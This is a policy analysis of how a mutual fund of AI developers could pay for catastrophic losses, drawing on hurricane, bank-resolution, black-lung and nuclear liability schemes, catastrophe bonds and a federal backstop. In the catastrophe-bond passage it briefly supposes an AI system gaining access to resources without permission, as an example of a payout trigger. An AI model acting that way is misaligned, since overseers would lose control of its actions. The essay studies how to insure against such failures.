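Florida set up its Hurricane Catastrophe Fund in 1993, the year after Hurricane Andrew. Companies that sell home insurance in the state must buy some of their reinsurance from it. They pay a premium each year based on models of that year's expected hurricane losses. Since 2009 the law has added a surcharge to build up cash, which rose in steps to 25%. The fund pays no federal income tax, so it avoids one of the obstacles that Jaffee and Russell described.

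This is yearly pricing with some compulsory saving on top, so it depends much less on a long forecast than a level premium does.

The fund accumulated money through a decade with few severe storms, then lost it to the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005, which cost it more than $9 billion. In 2006 it sold $1.35 billion of bonds to finish paying claims. From January 2007 the state repaid the bonds through an emergency charge of 1% on most property and casualty policies in Florida, including car insurance. The charge rose to 1.3% in 2011 and ended for policies starting in 2015.

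Drivers who had never owned a coastal home thus helped pay for storm damage to other people's houses. The arrangement worked because the charge was small, compulsory and spread over a very large number of policies. The law lets the state charge much more if necessary, up to 6% for one year's storms and 10% for several years' combined.

Florida also caps what its fund owes insurers, in recent years at $17 billion for one year's storms. If the fund cannot raise even that much, the insurers bear the difference. Such a cap keeps the fund solvent, but the losses it leaves with insurers can cause them to fail.

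Credit is the weak part of the design, as Florida learned in 2008. The legislature had greatly increased the fund's obligations the year before, hoping to make insurance cheaper, and the financial crisis then made it doubtful that the fund could sell enough bonds to meet them. That summer the state paid Berkshire Hathaway $224 million for a promise to buy $4 billion of bonds if hurricane losses were bad enough. Losses stayed below that level, and Berkshire kept the fee, which was 5.6% of the sum promised for a single season. The worked example assumes that keeping capital available to the AI mutual costs 5% a year. That is if anything a little low by comparison, although 2008 was an unusually bad year to seek such a promise.

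### A fixed target for Europe's banks

European governments spent heavily to rescue banks after 2008, and the European Union then made banks save for the next rescue themselves. The Single Resolution Fund helps pay to wind up or restructure failing banks in 21 countries. Its target is at least 1% of covered deposits, the deposits that national schemes guarantee.

Banks paid into the Single Resolution Fund for eight years, with larger and riskier banks paying more, according to Davi in *Banks, stop the 'levies' for the Single Resolution Fund*. They could pay part of their contributions with promises backed by collateral instead of cash. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that runs the fund, announced that the fund reached its target at the end of 2023, with €78 billion. Early estimates had put the target at about €55 billion, but the target rose as deposits grew during the years of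 contributions.

The levies then stopped. The Single Resolution Board checks each year whether the fund still meets its target. In early 2026 it found that the fund did, with more than €81 billion, so banks would pay nothing for a third year in a row. Investment income has been enough to keep up with the growth in deposits. If the fund fell short, the levies could resume, and after a large loss the Board could also demand extra payments of up to three times the normal yearly amount.

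This model is attractive for an AI fund in some respects, because members know roughly how large a fund they must build and when they can stop contributing, and nobody has to forecast losses ten years ahead. But the target is based on the size of the banking system, and a fund that reaches it can still be too small. The rules normally limit the fund's contribution to 5% of a failing bank's liabilities, after shareholders and creditors have absorbed losses equal to 8%. For a bank with liabilities of €2 trillion, 5% is €100 billion, more than the whole fund. Governments had agreed on a public credit line that would roughly double the fund's resources, but the treaty was still not in force when the fund reached its target.

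Since the fund opened in 2016, European regulators have dealt with several failing banks, including Spain's Banco Popular in 2017, without drawing on it to cover losses. The fund is therefore good evidence that an industry can be made to save on schedule, but it provides hardly any evidence about what happens after a catastrophe.

### Coal and the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund

Black lung is a disease that miners get from breathing coal dust, often decades after they started work. American law requires the miner's employer to pay benefits. Congress created the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund in 1978 to pay when no responsible employer could be found or the employer had gone bankrupt, and financed it with a tax on each ton of coal.

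The fund began with no savings and large liabilities for harm the industry had already done. It has borrowed from the US Treasury since its earliest years. Congress doubled the tax in the early 1980s and raised it again in 1986, to $1.10 a ton for coal from underground mines and 55 cents for surface-mined coal. The debt still grew. By 2008 it had passed $10 billion, and Congress forgave about $6.5 billion of it.

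American coal production has roughly halved since 2008, so the same tax raises much less for the fund, while retired miners keep falling ill. Congress twice let the tax drop to its 1978 rates, in 2019 and for most of 2022, before making the higher rates permanent. GAO had warned in 2018 that the debt could exceed $15 billion by 2050 if the tax stayed low.

Bankruptcies also raised the fund's costs. The government lets some large coal companies insure themselves if they put up collateral. GAO reported in 2020 that three bankruptcies between 2014 and 2016 had shifted an estimated $865 million in benefits to the fund. One of the bankrupt companies, Alpha Natural Resources, left behind about $494 million in benefits and had posted $12 million in collateral, or 2.4% of that amount.

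The Alpha case is the best argument for making AI developers provide security while they are rich. Even if the regulator had required ten times as much security from Alpha, it would have covered only a quarter of the amount needed. The fund's history as a whole is a less direct test of level premiums because the fund, like the old assessment societies, never had a reserve to run down.

### What went with survival

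The four funds compare as follows:

| | California Wildfire Fund | Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund | Single Resolution Fund | Black Lung Disability Trust Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays** | Shareholders of three utilities, and their customers | Home insurers, then most policyholders in an emergency | Banks in 21 countries | Coal producers, through a tax per ton |
| **Schedule** | $7.5 billion at the start, then $300 million a year, plus about $900 million a year from customers | Yearly premiums with a surcharge | Levies for eight years, then none while the target holds | A continuing tax |
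| **Target and its basis** | About $21 billion, from a fixed schedule of payments | No fixed savings target; yearly payouts capped at $17 billion | At least 1% of covered deposits | None |
| **Losses** | $1.13 billion paid; Eaton may use up the rest | More than $9 billion in 2004 and 2005 | None so far | Benefits above revenue for most of its history |
| **When money ran short** | A second account, financed by later payments | Bonds, repaid by a charge on policies | Not yet tested | Treasury loans, and forgiveness of part of the debt |

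All four funds made contributions compulsory, or nearly so. California's utilities formally had a choice, but all three joined. Compulsory payment therefore cannot explain why some funds did better than others. It may well be necessary, since a safe coal company or a sound bank would otherwise have had good reason to stay out. But the Black Lung fund had compulsory contributions from the first day and still fell into debt.

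The funds differ more clearly in whether their payouts are capped. Florida's fund has a maximum liability for each season, set in advance, and Europe's fund has a limit for each bank. Congress promised sick miners a benefit for as long as they or their dependants qualified, with no limit on the total. California's fund is in between, because it cannot pay out more than it has, but Edison still owes its victims everything above that. A cap would make it much easier for the AI mutual to survive, but it would leave open the question of who pays for losses above the cap.

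The power to raise charges helped most where using it didn't require a new law. Florida's officials could impose the emergency charge under existing rules, and Europe's agency can restart its levies after a yearly check. Raising the coal fund's tax required an act of Congress, which at times cut the tax while the debt was growing. California needed a new statute after Eaton and passed one within nine months, but the next attempt failed.

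Access to credit has a more mixed record. The Black Lung fund had the easiest credit of these funds, because it could borrow from the Treasury, yet it ended up in the worst trouble. A loan brings forward future contributions, so it helps only if enough contributors remain to repay it. Coal companies were disappearing while they owed the money. Florida's bonds worked because they were repaid by a large number of people who could not easily leave.

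The survival of the Florida and California funds has also depended on charging people far outside the group that causes or insures the losses, namely car owners in Florida and electricity customers in California. This can be seen as a strength of the funds or as a cross-subsidy to them. AI developers might find it harder to arrange. A household in Los Angeles cannot easily buy electricity from a company with no fires to pay for, but a business whose AI supplier adds a large surcharge can switch to a foreign developer's model or run one whose weights are public.

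### From four funds to AI

Four cases are too few to show which of these features keeps a fund operating, because there are more features than funds and the funds differ in many other ways. Only Florida's has used up its savings, borrowed, repaid the debt and continued. The European fund has not faced a serious claim, California's is in the middle of its first real test, and the coal fund needed a bailout. All four are also well known partly because governments kept them going. A fund that quietly closed, or that an industry avoided through lobbying, would be less likely to appear in this comparison.

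The failures are more informative than the successes, because one counterexample refutes a general claim. The Black Lung fund shows that a compulsory tax and a government loan are not sufficient. California's fund shows that an industry can pay in billions at the start, add to them every year, lose little for five years and still face ruin from one event. An AI fund could fail in either way. California's failure is more worrying because the fund's designers avoided the obvious mistake of saving too slowly.

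The comparison is further limited because AI catastrophes have no loss history. Florida's modellers have long hurricane records. California's legislators acted after two disastrous fire seasons and knew what they had cost, and European governments had just paid for a banking crisis. Even the coal fund's creators knew how many miners were already sick. All of them could relate the size of their fund to past events, and three of the four funds still ran short of money at some point.

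Developers could set a target like Europe's and save until their fund equalled 1% of some measure of the industry, such as yearly revenue. They would then not have to agree on growth rates. But European officials could compare their percentage with past bank failures, while AI developers have no past catastrophe from which to judge whether 1% of revenue is too much or a hundredth of what they need.

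## Sources of money beyond the reserve, and how to combine them

Developers who cannot tell how large their fund should be can still decide in advance who pays once it is empty. They could agree to be billed after a disaster. Owners of American nuclear reactors have been subject to such a bill for half a century. The law could also make developers liable for one another's damage, or they could transfer part of the risk to investors or rely on the government.

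### Price-Anderson and the bill after an accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to settle who pays for nuclear accidents. Nearly all the money now available under the Act would come from retrospective premiums, which reactor owners must pay only after a loss. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts. Each reactor site carries $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owner of every large reactor in the country pays an equal share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors taking part, that comes to about $15 billion (Trout and colleagues give an older figure of about $13 billion). A surcharge of up to 5% brings the total, including the private insurance, to about $16.3 billion.

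The private insurance is cheap. In 2025 the average site paid about $1.5 million for its $500 million of cover, or 0.3% of the limit. The insurers Trout spoke to wanted 6 to 10% of the limit to cover a frontier AI developer. The industry's own $15 billion costs the owners very little until there is an accident.

The money would arrive slowly, however. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, which limits the industry to about $2.3 billion a year. Collecting the full amount would take more than six years. A federal court must also approve a plan for distributing the money once payments pass 15% of the total.

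The limit exists to keep the owners solvent. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report to Congress, tested owners' accounts against bills of different sizes. They concluded that owners could afford between $20 million and $50 million a year, and that smaller companies and those with several reactors might fail to pay more.

These promises are untested, because no accident has yet required the other reactor owners to pay. The worst accident at an American nuclear power plant, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, well within the private insurance layer. The insurers performed well, and their adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families.

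For large reactors, the industry's liability ends at $16.3 billion. Congress has undertaken to consider further relief, but the act names no source of money for it, so losses above that limit remain with the victims unless Congress votes otherwise. Trout and colleagues describe the government as the third layer of the system, and Allen writes that it stands behind the other two, which may suggest more protection than the act provides. Arceneaux and colleagues collected estimates of the worst accidents at American plants, and the costs beyond the site ranged from $6 billion to $56.8 billion.

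In 1957 private insurers could offer only $60 million, so the government added a firm promise of $500 million. Congress introduced the retrospective premiums in 1975, and each new reactor then added another payer. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, insurers and owners could cover the original $560 million between them, and the federal promise to large reactors effectively lapsed. A young AI mutual could use the same arrangement, with the government carrying most of the loss at first and withdrawing as the industry's own resources grew. But the nuclear scheme grew because dozens of reactors joined it, and there may never be that many frontier developers.

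A cap on liability is harder to justify for AI than for nuclear power. Reactor builders and their suppliers told Congress they would stay out of the business without a cap. AI developers have already built their systems without one, so the public would get less in return for granting it.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) defends a capped version of the nuclear regime for AI. The developer alone would be liable for a catastrophe, whether or not it had been careless, and would have to carry insurance. Trout argues that bankruptcy already caps what victims can collect, so they gain if the legal cap is well above the developer's wealth and insurance covers the difference. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers any more careful. His reasoning is sound if that insurance is available, but the market currently struggles to provide $500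 million.

### Making rivals liable for one another

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a frontier AI developer causes a catastrophe it cannot fully pay for, all the other frontier developers must pay the rest. He bases this on the state guaranty associations, which made other insurers pay for Penn Treaty's failure. Rival developers, rather than victims, would bear the unpaid loss, but as with Price-Anderson, most of the money would be collected only after the disaster.

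Under Friedman's preferred trigger, the developer at fault must use up everything it has before its rivals owe anything, so its whole wealth works like the deductible on an insurance policy. But he notes that a developer close to failure might be the one best able to limit further harm, and that a less scrupulous buyer could acquire its technology in the bankruptcy. The law could therefore set the trigger at a fixed sum or a percentage of the developer's resources instead, or let an official decide. An earlier trigger would also spare victims a long wait while a bankruptcy court worked out what the developer could pay.

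Each rival's share would depend on how risky it is. The US deposit insurer charges banks by formula, and Friedman suggests a similar formula based on a developer's computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI. If $15.8 billion remained unpaid, a developer with 40% of the surviving firms' total risk score would owe $6.3 billion, and one with 10% would owe $1.6 billion.

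Friedman wants the formula to reward safety, but the inputs he names mostly measure size. A careful developer with a large model would pay more than a careless one with a small model. The formula would also need inspection results, and someone would have to carry out the inspections before the accident.

Friedman expects developers to do much of this themselves. A company that might pay for its rival's accident has a reason to watch the rival, press for outside audits and share its safety tools. Developers now have little financial reason to invest in such tools, because others can copy them and much of the benefit goes to strangers. He would exempt safety agreements from competition law if necessary.

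Nuclear power offers some evidence that this can work. Trout describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which reactor owners inspect one another's plants. The institute once took warnings that a utility's chief executive had ignored to his board and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which led to his removal. But AI developers, unlike the reactor owners, are competing to build better technology. Inspectors from a rival developer would see secrets worth more to the rival than any saving on future liability, so the members would probably have to hire outside inspectors.

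Sharing losses could also make each developer less careful, since others would pay for part of the damage. Friedman replies that this moral hazard already exists, because when a developer can go bankrupt, some of the losses from its risks fall on strangers who know nothing about its work and cannot restrain it. His scheme would move that cost to rival developers, who understand the danger and would press a developer harder to stop the more reckless it became. He would also consider treating the rivals' payments as a loan that the developer at fault would have to repay.

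Friedman's scheme gives a good answer on who should bear the loss but is weaker on how rivals could restrain a reckless developer. A mutual can threaten to expel a reckless member, but under this scheme the other developers would remain liable for the harm it caused. They would need a contract or a regulator that could make it change course. The scheme also depends on courts finding developers liable, as Friedman acknowledges.

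### A $15.8 billion bill for five developers

Suppose the $20 billion event from the worked example happens at the end of year 6, with $4.2 billion in the fund. The mutual must find another $15.8 billion. Five equal members would owe about $3.2 billion each, about 25 times the $127 million each pays in a normal year. If the developer at fault is bankrupt, the other four would owe $3.95 billion each.

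More than one might fail. The table, in billions of dollars, compares members who must cover the whole shortfall with members who each owe no more than a fifth of it, a cap like the one in Price-Anderson:

| Members able to pay | Bill for each, without a cap | Unpaid losses if the cap is $3.2 billion each |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 7.9 | 9.5 |

Without a cap on what each member can owe, every bankruptcy increases the surviving members' bills and could bankrupt another of them. A cap puts a known limit on those bills, but victims then lose whatever the bankrupt members would have paid.

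A rich developer could pay either bill. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, and $3.95 billion is about 3% of that. If every member were that rich when the disaster happened, billing them afterwards would be by far the cheapest way to cover the losses, because no capital would have to sit idle beforehand.

But the bill would arrive years from now, when money would be hardest to raise. A developer that had spent its cash on data centres would have to borrow or sell shares. At the 15% yield that CoreWeave's bonds reached in October, interest on $3.95 billion would cost about $590 million a year. A developer worth $100 billion could instead raise the $3.95 billion by selling a stake of about 4%, or about 10% if its value had fallen by 60%. A healthy company could survive that, but one whose customers were switching off their AI systems and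 whose own models regulators had suspended might not find a buyer for its shares. Lenders would also expect the bill and might withdraw before the mutual had collected anything.

Instalments would help the members. If the mutual copied the proportions of the nuclear scheme, each member would pay about $490 million a year for a little over six years. But victims would then have to wait, or the mutual would have to borrow against the later instalments. Florida's hurricane fund could borrow because a charge on millions of insurance policies backed its bonds. The mutual would need its loan just after an AI disaster, and its security would be the promises of four or five AI developers.

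### What collateral adds

Reactor owners have to prove every year that they could pay their share. The NRC's *Licensee guarantees of payment of deferred premiums*, a federal regulation, lets them do this in several ways. An owner can provide a bank's letter of credit or a surety bond, which is a similar promise from a specialist guarantor. It can arrange a loan in advance or put government securities in escrow, where it cannot use them. Or it can submit certified accounts showing that it could have the cash within three months.

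Certified accounts would be of little use for AI developers because they describe the company before the accident, whereas securities in escrow would still be available afterwards. If each member had set aside a quarter of its maximum bill, or about $790 million, and the developer at fault went bankrupt, the unpaid losses in the capped scheme would fall from $3.2 billion to $2.4 billion. If each member had set aside its full maximum bill, there would be no shortfall however many members failed.

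The money in escrow would also be available from the start. If the event happened at the end of year 2, the fund would hold only $1.3 billion, but five members with $3.7 billion each in escrow could cover the rest. No affordable level premium could raise that much by then. Members keep the interest on their securities while they are in escrow, and they get the securities back if no event happens.

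The collateral serves as solvency capital but stays in the members' names. A developer with plenty of government bonds could post them at almost no cost, but one without them would need a letter of credit. If the bank charged 2% a year, guaranteeing $3.2 billion would cost about $63 million a year, about half the member's yearly premium. The mutual should refuse letters from banks that have lent heavily to the AI industry.

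### Selling the risk to investors

Investors could provide money that does not depend on the members' survival. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil propose catastrophe bonds for AI, modelled on those that insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. A developer sets up a separate company, which sells bonds and keeps the proceeds in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, much like an insurance premium. If the bond matures without a catastrophe, the investors get their money back. If one occurs, some or all of their money goes towards the losses instead.

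Since the cash is in place before the disaster, nobody has to chase a debtor. The arrangement can still fail if the contract does not recognise the disaster when it happens. Reti and Weil discuss three ways to define it:

- Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow, and leaves both victims and investors in suspense.
- A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, allows a quick payout. But the measurement could miss a real catastrophe or pick up a harmless incident.
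- A threshold for AI losses across the whole industry avoids arguments about which developer was responsible, but weakens each developer's reason to be careful.

They suggest a combination in which a measurable failure moves the money into escrow and a court ruling releases it. This protects the money but does not speed up the court.

The proposal would also tie each developer's coupon to an independent safety index, so that safer developers would pay less. Several organisations already test models for dangerous abilities, but nobody has turned their findings into a score that investors would trust.

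Cost is a bigger obstacle. Reti and Weil assume that investors expect to lose 2% of their money a year and demand a further four to six times that for taking the risk, so the coupon is 10 to 14% a year. Covering the missing $15.8 billion at that rate would cost the mutual between $1.6 billion and $2.2 billion a year, compared with total premiums of $635 million.

The coupon would also rise as the event became more likely. In the worked example, the yearly chance of the event rises from 2.7% in year 6 to 10.3% in year 10, and the same formula gives coupons of 13 to 19% in year 6 and 52 to 72% in year 10. Investors would probably accept a smaller multiple on a loss this likely, but the mutual would still pay more each time it replaced a maturing bond. It could not promise its members a level premium if much of the money went on coupons.

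Reti and Weil expect the market to start small. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover, at most 3% of what the mutual needs. They think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, with help from regulation and growing confidence.

Trout and colleagues are more sceptical of catastrophe bonds. These bonds supply only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber insurance market, partly because investors, unlike reinsurers, must put up the full amount in advance. Developers also know far more about their systems than investors do. Somebody still has to inspect the developer and estimate the risk before the bond can be sold.

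That weakens one of Reti and Weil's arguments for their proposal. They argue that a lack of buyers for the bonds at a plausible price would suggest that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. It might equally mean that investors could not understand the bonds.

Investors like hurricane bonds because storms have little effect on the stock market. An AI disaster would probably lower the price of AI shares, so a bondholder who also owned those shares would lose money on both at once. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology companies. Specialist funds could do so, but they would want the bond's coupon to cover the cost.

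### A federal backstop, in stages

A government can borrow after a disaster that leaves others unable to pay, and taxpayers then bear the loss. Trout and colleagues argue that the government is already the insurer of last resort, because it cannot credibly refuse to help after a catastrophe. If it commits in advance, it can ask for something in return, such as security standards, access to information or a fee. It could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of advanced models, which no private inspector could produce.

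A backstop promised before the first AI disaster might also limit the wider economic damage by keeping insurers in the market afterward. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the attacks of September 2001 destroyed property worth about $42 billion in today's money, while the total economic loss was about $150 billion. They attribute most of the difference to fear, but insurers also stopped covering terrorism, which halted large building projects and grounded airlines whose lenders required the cover.

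In September 2026, Allen proposed that Congress prepare a backstop but introduce it in stages. He warns that it would be "authorized in the dark" without information on AI incidents and gaps in insurance. The first step would be a national database of AI incidents. The law would require companies to report severe failures, and they could report ordinary ones anonymously, as American pilots report near misses. Meanwhile, state insurance regulators would identify which AI losses businesses can no longer insure. Congress would then decide how much federal cover was needed, if any.

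Federal money would be used only after the industry's had run out. In Allen's illustration, taken from Trout and colleagues, each developer's private insurance would pay about $500 million, and then an industry pool would pay up to the low tens of billions. Developers would lose a great deal of their own money before taxpayers lost any. Allen prefers this to the terrorism programme, which Trout and colleagues call a straight subsidy and which, on the evidence they cite, has made policyholders less careful. Stetler's industry pool, limited to recurring losses, would suit level premiums better, but developers would have much less at stake in a catastrophe.

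Allen also wants the law to define a catastrophe precisely, including the type of model failure, the size of the losses and the official who certifies them. He cites the drug company Merck, whose computers were damaged by the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017. Its insurers argued that the attack was an act of war, which their policies excluded, and the dispute over about $1.4 billion lasted until January 2024. An AI catastrophe would be harder to define than a reactor accident, because reactors are at known sites, while a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses in different industries.

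Building the database first makes sense for routine losses, which will soon fill it with useful figures. It is less convincing for the backstop, because a hundred thousand reports of bad refunds and deleted files would be little help in estimating the chance of a $20 billion disaster. Such a disaster might also happen before the stages are finished. Congress could pass the definition and the procedure now, with a modest limit, and adjust the limit as it learned more.

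The government should charge developers for the backstop even if it never pays out. Allen says this will happen if private insurers prove able to cope, and that the backstop will then cost nothing. It would cost the government nothing, but a guarantee is valuable even when nobody uses it. Critics of Price-Anderson make this point about the cap on nuclear liability, which spares reactor owners the cost of insuring against the worst accidents.

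### Putting the layers together

None of these sources could replace the fund, but each could pay for losses that another handles badly. Suppose that half of the expected costs in the example now come from routine claims and half from the $20 billion event, so that its chance in any year is half what it was before. The mutual could divide the losses as follows:

| Layer | Who bears the loss | When the money is ready | Does saving early help? |
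|---|---|---|---|
| Routine losses | Members | Before claims arrive | Yes, if the cost forecast is roughly right |
| First $2 billion of a catastrophe | Members | Gradually, over ten years | Yes, for quick payments |
| Next $1 billion | Reinsurers and bondholders | At once for bonds, after a claim for reinsurance | Only to pay for the cover |
| Next $15 billion | Members, up to $3 billion each | After the event, from collateral first | Very little, but collateral does |
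| Above $18 billion, up to a legal limit | Taxpayers | After the event, by borrowing | Not needed, but a fee is fair |

The five members would together pay a level premium of $317 million a year for the routine layer. Saving early protects people with ordinary claims if the members run short of cash. The mutual should keep the resulting reserve, about $1.2 billion after six years, in a separate account. If it spent the money on a catastrophe, people with ordinary claims would go unpaid in the following years.

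Another $167 million a year would build the $2 billion catastrophe fund by the end of year 10, with $1.1 billion in it after six years. The fund could pay for temporary housing, medical care or emergency repairs in the first weeks after a disaster, as the insurers did at Three Mile Island, while the mutual collected the larger sums needed for the rest. Members would guarantee the missing part until the fund was full, so each member's maximum bill would start at $3.4 billion and fall to $3 billion as the fund filled.

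The market layer is small because reinsurers and investors are unlikely to sell much more at first. At the coupon Reti and Weil expect, $1 billion of cover would cost between $100 million and $140 million a year. The mutual might save money by having the market cover a higher, less likely range of losses instead, but members would then have to pay more before any outside money arrived. The inspections that come with market cover are also valuable, because investors and reinsurers can walk away from a developer that refuses to answer questions.

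Members' bills make up most of the scheme, and levelling cannot finance them. To save $15 billion over ten years, the members would need to pay $1.25 billion a year on top of their other payments, and they would still have far too little in year 2. Collateral solves the timing problem, at a cost that depends on how rich the members are. If they all bought letters of credit at 2%, they would pay $340 million in fees in the first year.

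If the event happened at the end of year 6, the catastrophe fund would pay $1.1 billion, reinsurers and bondholders $1 billion, the members $15.9 billion and the state $2 billion. If the developer at fault were bankrupt and no collateral had been posted, the victims would be about $3.2 billion short. The shortfall would be about $2.4 billion if a quarter of each member's maximum bill were in escrow. The law could have the state advance the missing money and recover what it could from the bankrupt developer, but taxpayers would then have a strong interest in demanding full collateral.

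A level payment does suit the state's layer. In the example, the expected cost of the last $2 billion rises from $5 million in year 1 to about $103 million in year 10, and a constant fee of $32 million a year would cover it. An early disaster would ruin a mutual that collected this fee, but a government could borrow the $2 billion and repay it from later fees, so it needs the forecast to be right only on average. The weakness is political, because Congress could let a fee on AI fall, as it did with the coal tax while the black lung fund was going further into debt.

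All the layers need to use the same definition of a catastrophe. If the bonds depended on a technical measurement and the federal backstop on an official's certificate, a disaster could qualify for one and not the other, and the members would have to cover an unplanned gap. Trout suggests defining "Critical AI Occurrences" by the size of the loss, the way the system failed, the kind of threat, and who or what was harmed. The parties could adopt a common list of such criteria and name one body to decide within weeks whether an event meets them, leaving the courts to decide later who was to blame.

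### Harm that money cannot repair

Even all the layers together would cover only a tiny fraction of the losses from the worst disasters people fear from AI. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, which is 800 times the loss in the example. He adds that someone might use AI to create a more contagious and deadlier virus. No industry could pay for a loss that large, and a government that borrowed to pay for it would be collecting the money from the same people it was compensating.

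Much of the harm would not be financial. Insurance can support a family after a death, but it cannot compensate the person who died. A larger fund would not help with such losses, and the mutual could only make them less likely, through inspections and premiums that make dangerous work expensive.
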